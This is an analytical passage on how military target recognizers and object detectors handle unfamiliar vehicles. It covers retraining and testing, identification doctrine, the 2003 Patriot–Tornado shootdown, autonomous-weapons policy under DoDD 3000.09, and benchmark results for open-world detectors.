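Critics object that each update produces a different recognizer, so earlier test results no longer apply. Bendale and Boult themselves warn that adding classes changes the probabilities of the existing ones. Suppose engineers add a new tank to the three vehicles in the running example, and the new tank's logit for the same chip is 5. The T-72's probability then falls from 99.1% to 72.6%. A recognizer that names a vehicle only when its probability is above 90% would have labeled the chip a T-72 before the update and would label it "unknown" afterward.

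*OpenCIL* (2024) studied the problem on a larger scale by combining four incremental-learning methods with 15 ways of detecting unknown inputs. It found that the updated models could be severely biased toward unknown samples and newly added classes. It proposes adjusting the energy score for both old and new classes during training, so an engineer who adds a class also has to update the rejection mechanism.

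Military testing normally takes much longer than retraining. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, calls for "rigorous" verification and "realistic" operational testing, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). In April 2026, Army evaluators completed a safety confirmation for a counter-drone system in five days, which Harris (2026) describes as rapid in *ATEC accelerates safety confirmation for Skyhammer c-UAS*. They were checking a whole system rather than a retrained recognizer, but even a much shorter review could take longer than the gap between two flights.

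Supporters can answer with automated regression tests, which run every new version on a fixed set of images and compare its outputs with the old version's. At 10 milliseconds per chip, MSTAR's 3,203 test images would take about 32 seconds. The software could block an update if accuracy on any old class fell by more than a set amount, or if the recognizer accepted as known too many vehicles that engineers had kept out of training. The test has to check each class separately, because a drop from 95% to 75% on one of ten equally common classes would lower overall accuracy by only two points.

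The type of update also determines how much testing it needs. If the features are frozen and τ is fixed, adding a prototype to Bendale and Boult's list can change a chip's label only to the new target's name. It can't change a label from T-72 to BMP-2, so testers can concentrate on the chips whose labels changed. DILHyFS recalculates all its prototypes when G changes, and full retraining also changes the features, so either could cause new confusion between old classes.

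Another safeguard is to keep the old system running. During the Overwatch flight, the pilot saw identifications from both the existing system and the new model, Trevithick reports. A disagreement can warn the pilot, though it doesn't show which is right. Army testers have also tried to shorten the wait by joining units' planned exercises, as DVIDS's *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign* describes for an air defense vehicle. That approach could also produce more realistic test data for recognizers, but only as often as units hold exercises.

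Automated tests are weakest for the target that prompted the update. An old class may have hundreds of stored images and the new tank only five, and any that engineers set aside for testing cannot be used for training. Later sightings can provide more test images if analysts check them independently. Analysts would need to check chips that the updated recognizer labeled "T-72" as well as those it labeled "new tank", or they would not find the new tanks that it still mistakes for T-72s.

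## The view that people and procedure should hold the unknown

Armed forces dealt with objects they couldn't identify long before they had neural networks. Their procedures include a category for such objects, further checks to make, and rules on when a crew may fire. Supporters of this view want crews to treat a recognizer's output as one more piece of evidence, alongside radio replies, flight plans and reports from other units, and not to let it settle what an object is or whose side it is on.

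In 2020 Colonel Sam Edwards, who directed robotics requirements for the US Army at Fort Benning, described to Fox News how this might work. A small drone spots an enemy tank, other sensors confirm the sighting, and a platoon leader chooses among several courses of action. If the tank might be a new type, the drone passes its data to a larger AI system for comparison. Edwards was describing a goal, and soldiers did not yet have this equipment.

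### Identity categories and permission to fire

US joint doctrine defines combat identification as characterizing a detected object accurately enough to support a decision on whether to engage it. The accuracy needed therefore depends on the decision. A crew under attack may only need to know that an aircraft is hostile, while an intelligence analyst may need the exact variant.

Air defense doctrine separates two kinds of evidence. Positive identification uses characteristics of the object itself, such as its appearance, radar signature, or reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Procedural identification uses position and movement. An aircraft that flies down an agreed return corridor at the agreed height and speed is probably friendly.

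"Positive identification" has another meaning in rules of engagement. In 2003, US ground forces in Iraq carried a card that defined it as reasonable certainty that a target was a legitimate military target. Soldiers who lacked that certainty were to contact the next higher commander. A recognizer's label can contribute to reasonable certainty, but the soldier has to judge all the evidence.

The US and NATO standards for military map symbols use seven main identities for reported objects, including tracks. A track is the record of one object's position and movement.

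| Identity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has put the track through the identification process yet |
| Unknown | Someone has evaluated the track but could not identify it |
| Assumed friend | Its behavior, characteristics or origin suggest a friend |
| Friend | It belongs to the user's own side or an ally |
| Neutral | It neither supports nor opposes the user's side |
| Suspect | Its behavior, characteristics or origin suggest an enemy |
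| Hostile | The responsible authority has declared it an enemy |

Whether a crew may fire depends on the air defense status as well as the aircraft's identity. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly, including an unknown aircraft. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile, which rules out an unknown aircraft except in self-defense. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defense or on a specific order.

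"Unknown" is therefore not always the cautious answer. If bad weather causes a recognizer to label a friendly aircraft "unknown" instead of identifying it correctly, a crew under weapons free loses a reason to hold its fire.

### Two meanings of "unknown"

In the identity standards, "unknown" is the result of an evaluation. A recognizer's "unknown" means only that a score crossed a threshold, perhaps because the object is a new type, the image is poor, or two known types fit equally well. The track is still pending until a person or another part of the system has weighed the other evidence. An operator who confuses the two meanings may wrongly assume that someone has already done so.

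A recognizer also assigns a type, while the identity categories mostly concern allegiance. In map symbols, the frame shows the identity and the icon inside it shows the type. "Tank, identity unknown" and "friend, type unknown" are both ordinary reports.

Suppose a sector contains 300 enemy T-72s and 100 friendly ones, some of them captured. A recognizer that never mistakes a T-72 for anything else still leaves a 25% chance that a given T-72 is friendly. If 90% of the friendly tanks transmit their positions and no enemy tank does, 310 tanks are silent, and 10 of those are friendly. Silence therefore raises the probability that a T-72 is hostile from 75% to about 97%. This check also makes a friendly tank with a broken transmitter look more hostile.

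The next table is the author's own analysis of how a recognizer's output could enter the process, not a quotation from doctrine.

| Machine output | Identity to assign for now | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| "T-72", with a high score | Pending, or suspect if only the enemy uses T-72s in the area | Check friendly positions, markings and behavior |
| T-72 and T-62 tied | Pending | Look from another angle, or report "tank" if the exact type doesn't matter |
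| Image too poor to name | Pending | Take another image or use a different sensor |
| Clear image unlike any known class | Pending, then unknown if the other evidence doesn't settle it | Send it to an analyst and save the data |
| "Unknown", with no reason given | Pending | Find out whether the image is poor, the types are tied or the object is new |

The last row takes the most operator time, and a single "unknown" score with a threshold produces that result. This is a practical reason to use recognizers that report different kinds of uncertainty separately, if those reports can be trusted.

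### The Tornado shot down in 2003

On 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and its display showed the missile coming straight at the battery.

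Patriot's computer classified tracks by programmed rules, including flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply. The rules for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many models available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. Investigators thought the rules should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. No neural network was involved and the Tornado was not a new type, but the error has the same form as a closed-set recognizer's because the missile class, in Scheirer's terms, included too much open space.

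The crew had about one minute and, in principle, three ways to use it:

- **Question the aircraft.** They did, and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery's interrogator for encrypted IFF worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- **Ask someone else.** The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery, and could not see the wider air picture.
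- **Wait.** The inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

They fired, in compliance with the rules of engagement for self-defense. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little time spent on false alarms. The defense minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft.

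The case therefore supports only part of the argument for people and procedure. A person made the decision and followed the procedure, but the result was still wrong because the procedure gave the displayed name nearly conclusive weight.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined this incident and two others from the same war. In one, a Patriot battery fired at another coalition aircraft, which brought the deaths to three. In the other, a US aircraft attacked a Patriot battery believed to be an enemy missile site. The board called Patriot's operating protocol, which was designed for heavy missile attacks, "largely automatic". The war instead involved nine ballistic missile engagements and 41,000 coalition flights. A system that mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

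The board recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Training may be the hardest of these to restore. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied.

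The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check between every aircraft and a control authority after takeoff, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure on the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence was carrying out these recommendations in May 2004. The US Army gave Patriot battalions satellite radios to reach higher headquarters and improved the software that classifies tracks. Most of these changes gave crews either more evidence or someone they could consult.

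### The F-15Es lost over Kuwait in 2026

Friendly fire destroyed three US F-15E fighters during the 2026 campaign against Iran, according to Congressional Research Service data reported by Valduga (2026) in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*. US Central Command attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses. Neither government appears to have published findings on how the jets were identified as hostile.

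Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) relays the fullest account, which comes from unnamed *Wall Street Journal* sources. Kuwaiti forces were on high alert during an Iranian drone attack and declared the F-15Es hostile when they appeared on radar. A Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot then fired three missiles and hit all three jets, whose six crew members ejected safely. If that is right, Kuwaiti forces declared the tracks hostile with little or no evaluation. Knowing the aircraft type would have helped a great deal, because Iran does not fly the F-15.

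Less than a day earlier, an Iranian drone had killed six US soldiers at a Kuwaiti port. US radar had not detected it, according to the Army review described in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Without a detection, there was no track for anyone to mark as pending.

### Will operators question the machine?

Critics of relying on people point out that having a human decision-maker in the Patriot crew did not change the outcome. An operator who sees "T-72, 99%" may stop looking for signs that the vehicle is something else.

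Removing the machine's label would not solve the problem, because people also make errors. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's system had recorded the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending.

In 2009, Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands tested how people respond to an "unknown" output. Participants in simulated combat used an aid that marked targets "friend" or "unknown", and some of the unknowns were friends. Participants who were told how reliable the aid was adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately than those who had to work it out for themselves.

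That suggests giving operators a reliability figure, but a fixed figure will become wrong as the share of novel targets changes. In the earlier example of 1,000 detections, the same detector's flags were right one time in seven where novel targets were rare and two times in three where they were common. An operator told "two in three" would trust the flags far too much after moving to a sector where novel targets are rare.

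Frequent false flags can also lead analysts to ignore correct ones. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton found in 1995 that most participants in an experiment responded to alarms about as often as they expected the alarms to be true. An analyst who followed up one flag in seven at random would investigate about one of the eight novel targets flagged in the example. A real analyst would probably do better by glancing at each image before deciding, though a novel tank that resembles a T-72 may not stand out at a glance.

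Designers can reduce operators' workload by requesting a review only when the answer could change what the unit does. They can also show the reason for a flag, or have the operator record a judgment before the machine's label appears. Displaying the existing system's identification beside the new model's, as in Project Overwatch, at least makes some errors visible.

### When there is little time to ask

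Some engagements leave no time for a review. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, has asked companies for systems that help gun turrets recognize and shoot down small drones. Military Times reports that the systems must detect drones at more than 600 meters, engage them at a minimum of 100 meters, and handle speeds of at least 30 meters per second. At that speed, a drone flying straight at the turret covers the 500 meters between those ranges in about 17 seconds. In that time the system has to track the drone and tell it from a bird, and the gunner has to decide and fire.

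The solicitation also requires a human in the loop. A person may be able to approve or veto a shot in seventeen seconds, but would hardly have time to consult another unit about an object that neither the gunner nor the software recognizes.

Supporters reply that commanders can make much of the decision beforehand. They can close an area to friendly drones, or order crews to fire on anything that approaches within a certain distance on a certain course. These rules don't require a type label, so they also cover drones nobody has seen before. But they move the risk to any friend or civilian who enters the area without knowing the rules, or whose equipment has failed. The Tornado followed the published speed and height procedures for its return, and the inquiry found that whoever wrote them had not properly allowed for the Patriot batteries.

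### A weapon with nobody to ask

The US policy in force is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (DoDD 3000.09, 2023). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that a 2026 presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days, but no revised version appears to have followed.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the earlier policy either. The Defense Innovation Unit's condition for its drone project is therefore stricter than the general policy.

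How much review a weapon needs depends on whether an operator selects its targets. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select targets itself, and three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. Several kinds of weapon are exempt from that review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, which leave the least time to examine an unfamiliar object.

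A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank does not. A weapon sent to find and attack any T-72 in a valley would therefore be autonomous, however accurately it recognized T-72s. Just Security describes a harder case, in which an operator selects a formation of tanks and the tanks scatter before a drone swarm arrives. A recognizer might confirm that a tank is a T-72, but not that it is one the operator chose.

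Adding a new vehicle to an autonomous weapon's target list can require another senior review as well as retraining, if the new target set differs substantially from the approved one. The directive also requires tests to confirm that the weapon's algorithms can be reprogrammed rapidly on new data, so a force could have an updated recognizer ready before getting permission to use it.

The directive has no explicit rule for an object that the weapon cannot identify. The closest provision says that a weapon must end an engagement or get more input from an operator if it can't complete the engagement as its commander and operator intended, within limits on time, area and other operational conditions. A commander could make confirmed identification one of those conditions, though the directive doesn't require it. An "unknown" output would then stop the attack or send a question back to an operator.

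When the radio link is jammed, the weapon cannot consult an operator, so it can only stop. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets by themselves after losing communications. The 2023 version drops that rule, though its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect. Autonomous weapons have no equivalent limit because they are designed to select targets without an operator.

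Critics object that an opponent could exploit a weapon that always stops when it is uncertain. Jamming the link and changing a tank's outline with panels or netting might be enough to protect the tank. The directive doesn't require the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets", so a designer has to decide how certain the weapon must be before it engages.

Chow's rule can be used to set that level. If attacking the wrong object is 100 times as bad as abandoning a valid attack, the weapon should continue only when the probability of a valid target is at least 99%. A softmax output of 99.1% for "T-72" is above that threshold, but about 3% of silent T-72s in the sector described earlier are friendly. If only enemy T-72s are valid targets, the probability falls to about 96%, and the weapon should stop. This estimate doesn't yet account for the possibility that the vehicle is a type missing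 from its training data, which would lower the probability further.

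## Are unfamiliar objects detected at all?

An operator can evaluate an unknown track only if a sensor system has reported it, and a recognizer can score an image chip only after a detector has drawn a box around the vehicle. In *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) warn that objects missing from the training data may be "misclassified or entirely ignored". The earlier sections dealt mostly with misclassification, and this one covers objects that are ignored.

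Suppose 100 vehicles of unlisted types drive past a sensor. If the detector finds 40 of them and the recognizer flags 70% of those as unknown, the system flags 28 of the 100.

| Outcome | Full system | Test on ready-cut chips |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as "unknown" | 28 | 70 |
| Given a known name | 12 | 30 |
| Never boxed | 60 | 0 |

A test on ready-cut chips supplies a box for every vehicle, so its 70% figure leaves out the 60 vehicles that the detector missed. Most of the MSTAR results described so far come from such chips, as do Safaei and colleagues' results on visible and thermal images. The full system would report 36 of the 100 vehicles if engineers raised the flagging rate to 90%, and 56 if they instead doubled the share of vehicles boxed.

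The 70% may also be wrong for the vehicles that get a box. A detector probably finds the vehicles most like its known targets, which are also the hardest to flag as unknown. Suppose the recognizer would flag half of the 40 vehicles the detector boxes and 90% of the 60 it misses. The chip test, which covers all 100, would then give 74%, while the full system would report only 20 vehicles.

### How training suppresses unlisted vehicles

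Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, works in two stages. A region proposal network gives each of many candidate boxes an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind. A second network then classifies the highest-scoring boxes as particular types of object or as background.

The proposal network learns objectness from boxes that people have drawn around known targets. Training compares each candidate box with these using intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *OSAD* (Xiao, Li and Wang, 2024), a study of aircraft in SAR images, treats a candidate as a positive example if its IoU with a labeled aircraft is above 0.7 and as a negative one if it is below 0.3. It then computes the loss on a random sample of 256 boxes.

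Suppose a training image shows two labeled T-72s and an armored bridgelayer that nobody labeled because it isn't on the list of classes to label. A box around the bridgelayer has an IoU of 0 with both tanks, so it is a negative example. The usual loss for a negative box with objectness score *s* is −log(1 − *s*), which is 2.30 at a score of 0.9 and 0.11 at 0.1, so training pushes the bridgelayer's score down.

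Random sampling offers little protection, because training repeats many times. If 20 of 100,000 candidates cover the bridgelayer and each sample includes 128 negatives, a single pass has about a 1 in 40 chance of including one of them. But Xiao and colleagues train for up to 20,000 steps, with 16 images per step from a set of 160, so each image is used about 2,000 times. Over those passes, the network would be penalized about 50 times for scoring the bridgelayer as an object. The second stage uses the same labels, so it also learns to classify the bridgelayer as background.

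A vehicle that an opponent has kept hidden won't appear in the training images, so the network never receives this penalty for that vehicle. The vehicle may still score poorly if it resembles the unlabeled vehicles that did appear. *Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection* (2026) also reports that missing labels on known targets blur the boundary between known and unknown classes and make detection worse.

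Detectors discard most of their boxes before producing their output. Xiao and colleagues keep the 1,000 highest-scoring proposals, remove those that overlap a higher-scoring box too much (a step called non-maximum suppression), and drop any with a final confidence below 0.05. A vehicle can therefore be missing from the output even if the detector drew an accurate box around it.

However, detectors don't always suppress unlisted objects. *Towards Open World Object Detection* cites work by Akshay Dhamija and colleagues in which detectors labeled unlisted objects as known classes, often with very high confidence, even though they had been trained to treat such objects as background. A detector might therefore miss an unlisted tank in one image and call it a T-72 in the next.

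### Open-world detectors

An open-world detector should draw boxes around objects whose classes were not labeled in its training data, mark them "unknown", and learn those classes later if someone provides labels. The main designs differ in how they prevent the detector from learning to treat such objects as background.

Pseudo-labeling turns some negative examples into positive ones. ORE, the detector in *Towards Open World Object Detection*, selects the proposals with the highest objectness scores that overlap no labeled object and trains on them as "unknown". If the bridgelayer still scores well early in training, it becomes a positive example. OW-DETR (2022) selects boxes by how strongly they activate the network's internal features. Both methods can also select a rock or a shadow. Xiao and colleagues object that ORE's proposals favor objects like the known ones, because the proposal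 network learned from those.

ORE's results also relied on labeled examples of unknown objects, which an engineer facing a hidden vehicle wouldn't have. In the test, an ordinary Faster R-CNN mistook unknown objects for known classes 13,396 times. Pseudo-labels and a loss that clusters each class's features reduced this only to 12,064. Adding an energy score reduced it to 8,234, but the team fitted that step on a validation set that included the labeled unknowns.

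PROB (2023) fits one bell curve to the features of all labeled objects, whatever their class, so it doesn't have to choose pseudo-labels. It gives a new box a high objectness score if the box's features lie near the center of the curve, then multiplies this score by the class probabilities, much as in the corrected version of Chow's rule. Decoupled PROB (2025) estimates objectness in an earlier layer so that it interferes less with naming objects. OWOBJ (2025) combines the bell curve with pseudo-labels and uses the objectness score to decide how strongly to treat an unmatched box as unknown.

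Class-agnostic proposal methods score a box by how well it fits an object, rather than by whether it contains one. Xiao and colleagues estimate how well the box is centered, *c*, and its IoU with the object, *b*, and use √(*c*·*b*) as the score, so a box with values of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. A network can learn what a well-fitted box looks like from T-72s and apply this to a bridgelayer, since both have edges that separate them from the ground.

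In *NEST*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a similar score, which they call a ranker, to predict each box's IoU with a labeled object. They leave boxes with an IoU of 0.3 or less out of the loss, so the network isn't penalized for scoring an unlabeled object highly. To choose that cut-off without using the test's unknowns, they hid five of 20 known classes and treated them as unknown. The detector found 60.4% of the hidden objects when the ranker also trained on boxes that barely overlapped a labeled object, and 70.6% when they left out boxes with an IoU of 0.2 or less. This ten-point difference directly measures how much negative examples can suppress detection of unlisted objects.

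### What the measures count

Unknown recall is the share of labeled unknown objects that the detector both boxes, with an IoU of at least 0.5, and classifies as "unknown". It is 28% in the opening example. *Open World Object Detection* (2024), a survey, also describes separate measures for the share of unknown objects that a detector locates (40% in the example) and the share of those located objects that it classifies correctly (70%). These show an engineer whether locating or classifying needs work.

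Absolute open-set error is the number of times a detector gives an unknown object a known name, 12 in the example. Wilderness impact measures how much those errors reduce precision, the share of known-name boxes that are correct:

wilderness impact = (precision without unknown objects ÷ precision with them) − 1

Researchers often measure wilderness impact at the threshold where the detector finds 80% of known objects. Suppose a detector gives known names to 1,000 boxes and is right about 800. If adding unknown objects to the test produces 100 more wrong boxes, precision falls from 80% to 72.7%, and wilderness impact is 0.10. *Unsupervised Recognition of Unknown Objects for Open-World Object Detection* (2023) expresses it as open-set errors divided by all the known-name boxes in the original test, which is also 0.10 here (100/1,000).

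A detector that never draws a box around an unfamiliar vehicle scores zero, the best possible result, on both error measures. If the detector in the opening example boxed 80 vehicles instead of 40 and flagged the same share as unknown, its open-set error would double from 12 to 24, although it would also flag twice as many vehicles as unknown. *Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) criticizes both measures because they don't count known objects labeled as unknown and they describe the detector at only one threshold.

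Unknown recall has the reverse weakness, because boxes on empty ground don't lower it. Zhang and colleagues note that a detector could find almost every unknown object by covering the image with a dense grid of "unknown" boxes. Researchers avoid measuring precision for unknowns because the usual test photographs contain many unlabeled objects, and a correct box around one would count as an error. *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* (2022) therefore adds a test on fully labeled scenes.

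### Results from 2022 to 2026

The most common test uses everyday photographs with 20 known classes and 60 unknown ones. Zhang and colleagues compiled these results:

| Detector | Year | Unknown recall | Absolute open-set error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR | 2022 | 7.5% | 10,240 |
| PROB | 2023 | 19.4% | 5,195 |
| RandBox, which trains on randomly placed proposals | 2023 | 10.6% | 4,498 |
| PROB with OWOBJ | 2025 | 23.6% | 3,102 |
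| NEST | 2026 | 43.5% | 4,376 |

Progress before NEST was slower than the table suggests, since *Open World DETR* (2022) had already reported 21.0%. NEST missed more than half of the unknown objects. It also made more open-set errors than PROB with OWOBJ, which may happen when a detector boxes more unknown objects.

Zhang and colleagues also traced what happened to each of the test's 15,704 unknown objects. When their detector had outputs only for known classes, it drew an accurate box around 67.3% of the unknown objects and labeled every one of those as a known class. It called trucks "car" in 66% of cases. They then added a "not known" output for both background and unlisted objects. The detector now boxed and correctly labeled 61.1% of the unknown objects but reported only 0.52%, because it kept just the 100 highest-scoring boxes per image.

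Background had taken their places, with a median "not known" probability of 0.84, compared with 0.69 for unknown objects, probably because a zebra looks somewhat like a horse while a patch of grass resembles no known class. Reversing the ranking alone raised unknown recall to 37.6%, and the ranker raised it to 43.5%. The 61.1% figure applies to this modified version of RandBox, so other detectors may lose unfamiliar objects at a different stage. An engineer can run the same trace on a military detector before deciding whether to retrain it or only change how it selects boxes.

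Two newer detectors, CROWD (2025) and DEUS (2026), are hard to compare with these. CROWD looks for boxes whose features differ from both known objects and background. DEUS builds on RandBox and disentangles the detector's features to reduce its bias toward known classes. Zhang and colleagues left out both detectors because the number of boxes they keep varies, with up to 10,000 per image in CROWD's public code.

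NEST can also assign an unknown object to a broader group, such as "animal" or "vehicle". In a test with 60 known classes and 20 unknown ones, it chose the right group for 49.5% of the unknown objects it detected, or 26.7% of all unknown objects. To report "tank, type unknown", a system would have to both detect the object and group it correctly.

### Tests on radar images

In *Radar target recognition based on open set YOLO*, Meucci, Ghio and colleagues (2022) trained a YOLO detector on SAR images of military vehicles, generated from MSTAR to contain both known and unknown targets. They developed two post-processing methods that let the detector identify the unknown ones. Because this approach doesn't require a new classifier, it would suit a detector already in service. But post-processing can only relabel boxes that YOLO has produced, so it can't recover a vehicle that YOLO treated as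 background.

Xiao and colleagues trained and tested their aircraft detector, OSAD, on 57 large images from China's GF-3 radar satellite. The images have a resolution of 1 meter and show eight aircraft types, labeled A to H. The training set had 830 aircraft of types A to E, and the tests added one, two or all three of the other types. OSAD uses class-agnostic proposals, context from the whole image, and a prototype for each known class. It calls an aircraft "unknown" if its features are too far from every prototype.

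The table gives average precision for unknown aircraft. This measure penalizes both false alarms and misses. PROSER, an earlier method, reserves an output for unknown classes. In the "mixed" tests, the images with unknown aircraft contained no aircraft types from the training images.

| Test | PROSER | OSAD | Open-set errors, Faster R-CNN | Open-set errors, OSAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unknown type | 5.4 | 6.5 | 35 | 32 |
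| 2 unknown types | 8.1 | 10.3 | 55 | 32 |
| 3 unknown types | 9.5 | 12.0 | 96 | 59 |
| Mixed, 1 type | 8.4 | 9.2 | 40 | 21 |
| Mixed, 2 types | 14.3 | 16.6 | 86 | 57 |
| Mixed, 3 types | 17.3 | 18.4 | 108 | 64 |

On known aircraft, OSAD's average precision was between 94 and 97 in every test, so the gap between known and unknown aircraft was much larger than the gap between the two methods. Faster R-CNN scored 0 on unknown aircraft in every test because it has no "unknown" output, but its open-set errors show that it boxed at least some of them. In the test with one unknown type, Faster R-CNN scored better than OSAD on wilderness impact (0 against 1.95, both multiplied by 100), even though it reported no unknowns.

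Xiao and colleagues attribute the higher scores in the mixed tests to background suppression, arguing that the detector did better on aircraft it had never seen than on those that had appeared unlabeled in training. This explanation fits how the detector was trained, but the mixed tests also contained a larger proportion of unknown aircraft, which can raise average precision even if the detector has not improved.

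A second dataset, of civilian airliners, gave much lower scores, from 0.2 to 7.9. Xiao and colleagues suspect that blurry images lowered the scores. Another possible cause is that one of the four known classes was "other", which may have absorbed unlisted airliners.

*Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery* (2026) reports higher unknown recall than RandBox on overhead images. Its example pictures show vehicles and windmills that RandBox missed. The paper also counts tennis courts as unknown objects, so higher recall doesn't necessarily mean that the detector finds more vehicles.

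### Finding more objects also finds more clutter

OSAD flagged an oil drum as "unknown". The drum was a real object outside the known classes, but Xiao and colleagues were looking for aircraft. *Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* argues that "object" is ambiguous, which makes it hard to specify which unknowns a detector should find. In a military scene, the candidates might include sheds, wrecks, fuel drums and rocks.

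Supporters of class-agnostic proposals accept more such detections in exchange for fewer missed vehicles. For example, in a test on photographs with 20 known classes chosen at random, NEST found 20.7% of unknown objects when limited to an average of 12.1 "unknown" boxes per image. OrthogonalDet (2024), which separates objectness from class features, found 14.4% with the same number of boxes. NEST reached 42.5% only when it was allowed its full 100 boxes per image for known and unknown objects together. Some of the extra boxes probably contained real but unlabeled objects, but an analyst would still have to look at them.

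False alarms add up across a large radar scene. Xiao and colleagues cut scenes as large as 20,000 by 20,000 pixels into overlapping squares of 1,024 pixels, so the largest scene yields about 600 squares. One false "unknown" per square would produce about 600 false alarms in a scene that might contain a handful of new vehicles. A user searching a small area for air defense launchers might accept that rate, but someone monitoring a whole border probably couldn't.

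Open-vocabulary detectors can limit clutter by searching only for named things, but they then miss anything nobody named. *Exploring Hierarchical Consistency and Unbiased Objectness for Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* (2026) generates its training labels from the names of new classes and acknowledges that these names may not be available in practice. It also derives an objectness score from a vision-language model. In its examples, this score was higher for real objects and lower for background than a region proposal network's, so pretraining on captioned images may help limit clutter even when the new object has no name. However, those examples are photographs, and radar clutter looks very different.

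Military engineers could also reduce suppression by labeling every vehicle in the training images as "vehicle", including types outside the known classes. *Towards Open World Object Detection* considers relabeling every object in large photograph collections impractical, but a military training set contains fewer kinds of object and its users mostly care about vehicles. The detector would then no longer be trained to treat the bridgelayer as background, and it would have a clearer basis for rejecting the oil drum. It could still miss a new weapon that doesn't look like a vehicle.

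## Do the detectors survive changed conditions and lookalike vehicles?

Once a detector has drawn a box around a vehicle, the recognizer has to determine whether the vehicle is new. A useful recognizer accepts a known tank, such as a T-72, and rejects a new one, whether or not the ground is familiar. But snow, a different field or a different radar angle can change an image more than replacing one tank with another.

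Suppose unknown scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Under training conditions, T-72s average 0 and a new tank that resembles them averages 1. T-72s in snow average 2.

| Threshold | T-72s flagged, training conditions | T-72s flagged, snow | New tanks flagged, training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 16% | 84% | 50% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 64% | 26% |
| 3.00 | 0.1% | 16% | 2% |

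In this invented example, the recognizer flags a larger share of the snowy T-72s than of the new tanks at every threshold. Its AUROC for telling new tanks from snowy T-72s is 0.24, much worse than chance. People who trust a classifier's scores would expect better results on real data than would people who think the scores measure the wrong quantity.

### How to count a known vehicle that looks different

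*ImageNet-OOD* (2023), which introduced the photograph set of that name, describes three conventions in the literature for treating known objects under changed conditions. One counts them all as out-of-distribution, so a detector should flag them. Full-spectrum detection counts them all as known. Failure detection counts an object as known only if the classifier names it correctly, because rejecting an image the classifier would have misnamed does no harm.

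The choice can change whether a detector is judged good or bad. Suppose a recognizer processes 100 images of T-72s in snow and names 60 correctly. The detector flags 50 images, which are 35 of the 40 that the recognizer misnamed and 15 of the 60 that it named correctly.

| Convention | Correct flags | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All changed images are out-of-distribution | 50 of 100 | None possible |
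| Full-spectrum detection | None possible | 50 of 100 |
| Failure detection | 35 of 40 | 15 of 60 |

Failure detection suits a user who wants to know which labels to trust. A user looking for new equipment needs the full-spectrum count, because an analyst who checked any of the 50 flags would find an ordinary T-72.

*ImageNet-OOD* also reports that every detector it tested responded to covariate shift.

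### Full-spectrum tests on photographs

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues measured how much changed conditions degrade detection on ImageNet. They kept the unknown images the same and added three sets of images to the known ones. One set has 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, another shows the known categories in different styles, and the third contains newly sampled photographs of them. For most methods, the AUROC on near unknowns fell by more than ten points.

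| Method | AUROC, ordinary knowns | AUROC, altered knowns added |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.760 | 0.608 |
| GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients | 0.730 | 0.627 |
| SHE, which compares features with a stored pattern for each class | 0.738 | 0.612 |
| MOS, which arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy | 0.729 | 0.662 |

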